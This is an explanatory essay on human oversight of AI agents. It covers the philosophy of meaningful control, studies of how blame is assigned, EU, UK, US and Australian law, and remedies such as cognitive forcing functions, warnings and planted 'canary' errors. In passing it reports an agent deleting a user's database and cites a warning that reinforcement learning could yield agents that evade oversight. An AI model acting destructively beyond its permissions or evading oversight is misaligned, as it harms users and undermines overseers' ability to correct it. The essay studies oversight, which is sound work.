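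*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* starts with the overseer instead of the system. Its four conditions for effective oversight are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. It defines each more precisely than these short descriptions suggest.

- Causal power excludes "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. It doesn't always require a way to stop the system. With software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.
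- Epistemic access doesn't require complete knowledge, only enough to reduce the risk.
- Self-control covers quick reactions, as when someone hits the stop button by reflex because a factory robot is about to injure a worker. An overseer lacks it if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions matter because an overseer can misuse a good override. A racist in charge of admissions software could use it to overrule high rankings for people of colour.

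The first three conditions are also the paper's definition of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who wants to reduce the risk. The manager didn't know during those four seconds that anything was wrong, so by this definition she was not responsible for stopping the emails.

The definition and the tracing condition can seem to conflict when people impair their own self-control. An overseer who stayed up all night may be unable to concentrate when an alarm sounds. Under the definition, she lacks self-control at that moment and is not responsible for responding, but tracing leads back to her decision to stay up. The four conditions give the same answer as tracing only if one applies them to that earlier decision too.

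Other researchers want people to be able to intervene without watching all the time. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that intervention should be an exception, and that an organisation should replace or reconfigure a system its staff must routinely correct. He considers an emergency stop too crude because it ends the whole process. A driver whose car is parking itself may only want to pause it while children walk past, or steer around the ground beside a tree herself and then let the car continue. But someone who seldom watches needs another way to learn that she should step in.

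*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers look for problems across many cases and may retrain the system, while compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. Only real-time oversight requires someone who can act before a particular output does harm.

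Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, whereas the four conditions describe what an overseer can and wants to do. A manager might therefore meet all four conditions and still prevent little harm, because an automatic check already stops most of the agent's mistakes.

### Control that exists on paper

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons should count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they may be those of designers, programmers or legislators as well as the operator's, and accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. If the manager's employer wants an empty inbox while a customer wants an answer to her complaint, an agent that deletes complaints could track the employer's reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the condition can still disagree about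 whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the values it should follow. They also leave designers to set a reasonable threshold for reliability.

An employer could meet the tracing condition only on paper by naming the manager as the accountable person, giving her an hour's training and having her sign a form. A better check would be to ask her to predict what the agent will do with unfamiliar messages. If neither she nor anyone else can predict that well enough, the tracing condition isn't met, but that doesn't determine who should compensate the customers.

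The four conditions for effective oversight have a similar weakness, because they require "sufficient" knowledge and a "sufficient" causal connection without saying how much is sufficient. The paper defends this vagueness on the grounds that different systems need different amounts of control, and it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is a reasonable philosophical position, but a company still has to decide whether four seconds is enough time for effective oversight.

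Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have tried to turn tracking and tracing into something designers can work with. They propose four properties:

1. Designers specify the situations in which the system may operate, including the moral limits as well as the technical ones.
2. The people and the system have suitable and compatible representations of each other, the task and the surroundings.
3. A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
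4. Clear links connect the system's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property would rule out the manager's arrangement, because she has full responsibility for the emails and almost no ability to stop them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

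### How a manual mode attracts blame

Observers often don't match blame to a person's ability to intervene. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that people blame a human more for a machine's mistake if she had the option of taking over. They report that this happens even when she lacked the time or ability to do so.

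Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control*, a 2024 summary of this research (not the earlier study of social media feeds with the same title), describes the experiments. In the first, 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Most wanted the manual mode, even though they had read that the car drove better by itself.

In the next experiment, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car in 2035 that was safer than human drivers. It swerved into traffic by mistake and hit another car, and both drivers were badly hurt. Half the participants read that the car had no manual mode. The others read that it had one, but the owner had chosen to let the car drive. Participants rated how morally responsible the owner was, how much criticism and punishment he deserved, and how angry they felt with him. Overall, they condemned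 the owner more when the car had a manual mode.

Participants considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions of the story, but they considered it less liable in the version with a manual mode. The researchers found the same pattern in stories about a surgical robot, an AI system that read X-rays and a program that chose investments.

Arnestad and colleagues looked for the reason in a further experiment with 454 Americans, who read about an autonomous car that injured a child. If the car had a manual mode, participants saw the human more as a cause of the accident and thought more about how she could have prevented it. Both reactions were associated with more blame, even when the AI was less likely to make mistakes than a person. The researchers suggest that people can accept that a machine is safer in general and still think a human would have done better in that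 moment.

Only the owner with a manual mode could choose whether to let the car drive, so observers may have blamed him for letting it drive as well as for failing to take over. The story of the 2035 car doesn't separate these two reasons for blame. But the car was the safer driver, so his choice to let it drive is no obvious reason to blame him more.

### Drivers who could not have helped

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people consider a driver's ability when assigning blame. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a partially automated car drives well for a long time, then meets an unknown situation and requires the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to, and the car crashes.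 The driver had been watching the road in one story, and in the others had been looking for a podcast, reading news articles, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants recognised that a distracted driver would be less aware of the situation and less able to take control. Yet their ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they assigned. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as drivers who had chosen to do something else. On a 100-point scale, estimated responsibility was about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer when the driver was less able to intervene.

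Beckers and colleagues argue that people's responsibility should be consistent with their ability to control the car, which makes this much blame seem unreasonable. But participants defended it in many of their comments, saying that the driver had earlier chosen to use such a car and should have known from the manual that it needed supervision.

That argument is fairly strong against a driver who decides to read the news but weaker against one whose mind wanders, since people can't decide to stay attentive for hours and drivers may not know how much automation affects their attention. The few participants who mentioned such limits assigned the driver less responsibility. The researchers had not told participants about the evidence on attention, so better-informed people might judge differently. Of the 250 people recruited, 201 never or rarely drove a partially automated car.

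The two studies suggest different reasons for the blame. Participants in Arnestad and colleagues' study seem to have thought that the human could have prevented the accident. If so, observers can overestimate how easily errors can be corrected, just as users can. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' study saw that the driver was less able to prevent the crash, but blamed the driver anyway. A company therefore can't count on protecting its operators from blame by explaining how little they could do.

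### When people blame the machine

People don't always blame the human. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers cars that two drivers controlled jointly. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports a study of 198 people who read about a human or a machine driving alone. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) reports on a representative UK sample of 988 people, who were questioned about air traffic control and driving. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) covers cases where a human and a machine both acted autonomously, with 628 participants in all.

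| Study | Situation | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Shared control, one driver made a mistake | Whichever driver made it |
| Awad and colleagues | Shared control, both made a mistake | The human |
| *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* | A human or a machine drove alone and made a mistake | The machine |
| Mei and colleagues | A human used an AI tool | The AI |
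| Mei and colleagues | A human supervised an AI "trainee" | The human |
| Mei and colleagues | An AI "manager" controlled everything | The AI |
| Meier and colleagues | A human and a machine both acted autonomously | Whichever broke the norm |

*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that when a human and a car shared control and both failed, people blamed the human more, whether the human was the primary or secondary driver.

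Humans seem to attract more blame when their job is to supervise or back up a machine. The result for the AI trainee is less striking than it looks, because in the researchers' account of that failure the supervisor had failed to intervene, so the human made a mistake as well as the machine. But the human also made a mistake in the account for the AI tool, misjudging the situation after the AI miscalculated, and there people blamed the AI more. A duty to supervise may therefore add to blame beyond the mistake itself, although the stories differ in too many ways to be sure.

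Adding a supervisor can also reduce the blame that others receive. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one. They judged the other parties whom the law might hold liable less responsible, and less deserving of punishment, when the system was supervised. Together with the lower liability for manufacturers in the manual-mode experiments, this gives a company a reason to add an override that hardly works, because customers want one and the company may be blamed less when the machine fails.

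### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest person takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had only limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it in a similar way.

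*Hiding Behind Machines* likewise warns that operators might become scapegoats for technical failures, because people still focus on human responsibility where human control has declined. It also considers the opposite possibility, that artificial agents may help people evade punishment.

The prosecution of the Uber operator in Tempe is a useful test of Elish's idea. In 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

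Much of this fits the Uber case. The operator made none of the company's design or staffing decisions, and the NTSB had also faulted Uber, but only she was convicted of a crime.

The case fits Elish's idea less well in another respect, because her idea concerns people with limited control. The operator had a working brake and, in the NTSB's view, would probably have had time to use it if she had been watching the road. She may have lacked self-control, one of the four conditions for effective oversight, since supervising a reliable car is dull and attention lapses in dull jobs. But looking at a phone is more of a choice than daydreaming. She deserved some blame, so the stronger complaint is that the criminal law placed all of it on her.

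According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, part of the explanation is that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, which is a stricter standard than many civil claims have. Prosecutors can describe one person's glance at a phone much more easily than they can show that a particular manager had the knowledge and intention to commit a crime when a company made a series of design decisions.

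The pilots of the Lion Air flight that crashed had weaker control. They could disable MCAS with switches, but had little time or information to work out that they needed to. Blaming them for not using the switches would be much closer to creating a moral crumple zone than the Tempe prosecution was.

The prospect of blame can also change how people oversee a system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* suggests that having to justify their conduct may make overseers more attentive. But overseers who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they could explain overriding it. After the price-list mistake, the manager might instead stop the agent whenever it does anything unfamiliar. Neither reaction would give her more time, because the agent could still send 300 emails in four seconds, and anyone who replaced her would have no better chance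 of stopping it.

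## What does the law require of a person who can override?

The office manager's employer gave her a stop button that she could not press in time. Whether an employer may rely on such a button depends partly on what the agent does. European and British law is much stricter about an agent that sorts job applications and emails the rejections than about one that tidies a mailbox.

The main rules differ on when a person should correct the machine and whether anyone has to show that the correction works.

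| Rule | When a person should correct | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use | That people can oversee it effectively, with no set catch rate |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | During the decision, or afterwards on request | Nothing in advance, though a court may ask who really decided |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | During the decision, or afterwards on request | That the human involvement was "meaningful", if the company claims there was any |
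| US Directive 3000.09, on weapons | Mostly before launch | That the weapon works as intended in realistic tests |

### Understanding, overriding and stopping

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people at a distance by their faces. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

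- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

This list covers noticing an error, judging it and having a control that works, but it leaves out time. An AI recruitment agent could satisfy the whole list and still send rejections faster than anyone could read them. Article 14 sets no minimum time for review or minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it doesn't require the provider to measure how often they succeed. A court might still decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that fast.

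The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological finding, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether making overseers aware of the bias is enough. System design and working conditions also cause it, and the duty to raise awareness falls mainly on providers, who don't control workloads at the companies that use their systems. Laux and Ruschemeier also see difficulties in enforcing such a duty. Their doubts fit the evidence from Volvo's test track, where drivers with explicit instructions about the car's limits still hit obstacles they were looking at.

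The strictest rule, for remote biometric identification, requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because Cymek's second inspectors spent less time on an image when they could see the first inspector's marks. However, EU or national law may waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, and the authorities in those areas are likely to be among the technology's main users.

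None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that lawmakers moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline implementation EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

An overseer can easily reverse a recommendation, for example by moving a rejected application back to the shortlist, but not a rejection the agent has already emailed. Article 14 lists disregarding, overriding and reversing as alternatives, so it doesn't expressly forbid irreversible actions. However, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise harm, and the measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy. A stop button alone would protect only the applicants the agent had not yet reached. The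 most natural reading is that a person must be able to step in before a high-risk agent does something irreversible, for example by approving rejections before the agent sends them.

The "safe state" requirement is also harder to meet for an agent than for a factory machine. Halting the recruitment agent after it has deleted the old applications but before it has saved the shortlist may leave the company worse off than letting it finish.

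Providers have had little official help with such questions. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act doesn't define "agent". As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a working draft. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways nobody can trace. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could produce agents that evade oversight.

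Many agents fall outside Article 14 because the Act classifies systems mainly by their field of use. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, an agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk, but one that writes and deploys code generally isn't, even if it has access to a company's infrastructure. Article 14 would therefore probably not have covered the Replit agent that deleted Lemkin's database or the OpenClaw agent in Yue's inbox.

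### Who made the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has warned organisations that these safeguards cannot be token gestures.

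The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole. If a clerk approves every rejection the recruitment agent proposes, the company can claim that a person decided.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that claim harder to defend, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency could deny making any decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

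The Court thus considered both what lenders were free to do with the score and what they did with it. This is better than treating anyone who can override as the decision-maker. But a high rate of agreement with the score, like the approval rates for coding agents, doesn't show how carefully the bank's staff checked it.

### The British test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

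The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. Under its practical test, as Leiu (2026) describes it in *Automated decision-making*, the reviewer must be able to review the decision while it can still be changed, and must have the power to change it, suitable training and the relevant data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* adds that designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. The company therefore couldn't argue that its manager took part in every rejection by having once set the agent's criteria.

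This test matches the steps of a successful correction more closely than Article 14 does, because it covers timing as well as knowledge and authority. But it still concerns the conditions for a good review more than the results, so the manager could have the training, the files and enough time to read them, and still approve everything.

The same Act also made fully automated decisions easier to justify. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. For decisions that don't use sensitive data, a company must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention.

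A company that discovers its reviewers approve everything could therefore drop the reviewers and offer appeals instead. This might be better than a pretence of review, since applicants would at least know that no one had read their applications. But any correction would come later, and the applicant would have to ask for it.

Many employers seem unsure whether their hiring decisions are solely automated. The ICO studied recruitment at more than 30 employers, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many employers were probably relying on solely automated hiring decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human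 involvement inconsistently. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the ICO expected to publish final guidance later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government left most of the work of correcting errors to the people its system had wronged. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Recipients had to declare their income every fortnight, which determined their payment for that fortnight. The tax office held only totals for longer periods, often a whole year, so the scheme spread each total evenly over the period and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had declared.

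Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She reported everything correctly. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

The government wrote to people like her and asked them to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't show that the average was wrong, the government could use the average to calculate a debt. They often needed payslips or bank statements several years old. Officials had previously done much of this work themselves, and could require employers to hand over records. After automation, the number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

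To correct a false debt, the student had to receive the letter, realise that the government had averaged her income, and find her old payslips in time. She had less information than the agency at every step. Someone who assumed that the government had checked its figures might have paid.

From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts that were based on averaging. But the department neither appealed these decisions nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so one recipient's successful appeal did not help other recipients. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

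When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme went ahead even though government lawyers had advised that averaging was not a lawful way to establish these debts. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, a harm that repaying the money could not undo.

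The Commission's 57 recommendations included a clear way for people affected by automated decisions to seek review, explanations in plain language, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. Those experts could have found the flaw in averaging without a recipient having to appeal.

### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Ben Green doubts that governments can rely on an official's review of a decision before it takes effect, though this might seem a better safeguard than an appeal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human input to be meaningful.

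Green reviews evidence that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that by assuming they can, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem legitimate and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. A legislature that believes officials will catch an algorithm's errors may approve a system it would otherwise reject.

The same confidence exists in companies. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a practitioner who complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

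Green also objects to relying on review after a decision, because that puts the burden on the person harmed. He would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works before using one. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have had to show that averaging identified real debts and that recipients could correct false ones. A trial on a few hundred old cases with known earnings might have exposed the problem.

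*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* partly answers critics of oversight. The paper warns equally against dismissing human oversight and against writing "effective" oversight into law before anyone has defined what makes it effective. This is a fair objection to the claim that oversight never works, but it does little to weaken Green's burden of proof, since an agency with a good system of oversight could produce the evidence.

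Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that human overseers are unreliable and may lack competence or have bad incentives. He would keep them, but within institutions designed not to take their reliability for granted. Like Green, he would require a justification for human oversight, but he is more confident that it can be improved.

In practice, evidence about oversight can be hard to produce. Gaube and colleagues point out that the legal criteria are difficult to turn into tests, and that standard evaluation methods may not show how oversight works in an organisation. An agency could also test its most careful officials on easy cases and present the result as proof. Officials working without an algorithm make mistakes too, so a demanding standard could preserve a manual process that treats people worse. Green's proposal seems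 strongest if the agency must compare its algorithm and overseers with the process they would replace, and if someone outside the agency chooses the test cases.

### Judgement before a weapon is launched

An air strike can't be reversed on appeal, so rules on weapons have to rely on decisions made before the strike. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the period of an attack, and then let the weapon select targets within those limits.

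The directive doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate, and US officials have argued that the amount depends on the weapon and the situation. This flexibility makes sense for a ship's defences, because incoming missiles may leave no time for approval. It also makes the requirement hard to enforce, because the military largely decides what is appropriate for its own weapons.

The directive is more specific about testing than the civilian laws. The department must test weapons under realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. It must also train operators and give them clear controls for activating and deactivating a weapon. Senior officials must approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. But the directive doesn't set a minimum share of wrong targets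 that operators must catch. And because it is departmental policy, the department can change it without new legislation.

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The person who activates an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements in advance, which is harder because they may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

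Countries have argued for more than a decade about adding rules on autonomous weapons to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty which restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), countries instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution from the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

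*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block an instrument when the experts finish their work in 2028.

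## What keeps human oversight effective?

The law mostly requires that a person be able to correct a machine, and leaves it to employers to make that person good at it. If an office manager oversees an AI agent, her employer could slow her down, warn her about the agent's mistakes, test her, or give her fewer decisions to make. A remedy has to help her catch enough additional mistakes to justify the time it takes, without making her refuse many harmless actions. She also has to find it tolerable, because she may work around a safeguard she hates.

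### Thinking before accepting the answer

Medicine and aviation use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions because they make a person think before continuing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with an AI adviser.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI recommended a swap, but in a quarter of the pictures it missed the main source of carbohydrates. In the ordinary designs, people saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, or click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table gives their results for the meals that the AI got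 wrong.

| Design | Found the right ingredient to replace | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Recommendation visible at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing function | 27% | 48% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers, a gain of 0.66 standard deviations. They reduced wrong choices copied from the AI by less, 0.36 standard deviations. People using them still did much worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people commit to an answer over simply making them wait.

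Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing function and 56% without. Since people with a forcing function did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right, by roughly five percentage points. That trade-off would make sense for permanent deletions, where a missed error does far more harm than a needless refusal, but not for archiving newsletters.

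People may dislike designs that force them to think. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort. In the meal experiment, participants caught the AI's errors best in the designs they liked and trusted least. But the average difference in liking was small and not statistically significant (3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the ordinary ones). Only people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking made significantly better complete swaps with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong, and they were the ones who liked those designs less.

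### Pausing only when trust is high

A designer could annoy people less by slowing them down only when they are likely to be careless. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with participants who each answered 30 questions. For each question, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final one. They then learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

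In the experiment on pauses, groups of 30 people answered school science questions with an AI that was right 71% of the time. Whenever someone's trust was above 8, the software made them wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could respond. These pauses made people less likely to switch to a wrong answer. When trust was low, the software showed a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, but this did not make people more likely to accept right answers.

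Everyone in these experiments committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, but some still accepted its errors. In a version with medical cases, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried showing people a reason why the AI might be wrong. Showing it only when people's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. Showing it every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading it. This is a good reason to use friction sparingly.

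It is hard to tell when someone trusts the machine too much. The participants reported their trust after every question, which people would not do all day at work. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the history of right and wrong answers, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Participants also learned the right answer each time, whereas the manager may never find out that she approved a bad deletion.

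Her employer could avoid the problem by tying the pause to the action rather than to her state of mind. At £20 an hour, a 30-second wait costs about 17p. On the earlier figures, close attention was worth about £40 for a £10,000 supplier payment and 8p for an archived message, so the wait is worthwhile for payments but not for archiving.

The manager also needs enough time to use the pause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that adding friction under an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases. If she has an hour for 200 requests, a 30-second wait on each would take 100 minutes, so she would have to rush or skip something.

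### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people about AI error costs almost nothing, and few would object to it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether it works. Participants imagined being clinicians and classified tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of cells.

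| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | Errors on samples the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of the advice is correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2: 198 people | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 3: 243 people | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
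| | The same warning, but no AI advice followed | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning can cut these errors roughly in half. (The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant.) But in the third experiment, which repeated the second, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. It may have had some effect after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had read the warning then got 15% of these samples wrong, compared with 24% for those who had not read it and 6% for those who had never had advice. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never had advice, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

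The 4% in the last row shows that the task was easy. People made most of the errors because the AI suggested them, and they don't seem to have thought the AI was infallible. In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, slightly more than the true figure of 17%. They knew it often made mistakes but did not apply that knowledge to the sample in front of them. Under a legal duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, like the one in the EU's AI Act, the manager could easily know about the bias and still not apply that knowledge to a particular decision.

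### Planting errors on purpose

Most requests from the manager's agent are harmless, so her employer can't tell from her approvals whether she is reading the requests. The employer could find out by adding some harmful ones itself.

Airports test and train baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might otherwise work for years without practising on one, and her supervisor would be unable to measure how often she catches them.

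People tend to miss what they hardly ever see, so the method gives screeners planted images to find and tells them promptly when they have missed one. Feedback seems to help people who review code too, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved more hidden defects after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. But a good score on planted images doesn't prove that a screener would spot a real bomb, which might look unlike anything in the software's collection.

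*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting known errors, called canaries, in the output of AI agents. It suggests that employers give workers who miss a canary a break, a change of task or more training. The position paper reports no trial of the idea. An employer could plant the errors safely by changing only the text of a permission prompt, as Anthropic did in an experiment with paid testers.

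A small number of planted errors can show how well a person catches real ones. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a manager catches nine in ten harmful requests or three in ten. The employer plants ten harmful requests in a month and sets a pass mark of seven. If the manager catches three in ten, she has about a 1% chance of passing, and if she catches nine in ten, she has about a 1% chance of failing. This works only if the planted requests are as hard to spot as real ones.

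Planting harmful requests may not make a reviewer more attentive, because harmful requests would still be rare. If one real request in a thousand is harmful, adding ten planted ones per thousand raises the rate to only about one in ninety. Feedback on whether the reviewer caught the planted requests may therefore help more than the higher frequency.

The tests take little time, but the manager may resent them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the results to judge performance, and that people may change how they work in order to score well. The manager might also start to assume that every alarming request is a test, which would do little harm as long as she still refused each one.

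### Fewer and larger decisions

All these remedies take up the manager's attention, so her employer might do better to ask her for fewer decisions. She could approve the agent's plan for the whole inbox, let it archive and label messages without asking, and separately approve only actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as permanent deletions and emails to suppliers. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, having people review related changes together, and requiring explicit verification before consequential steps.

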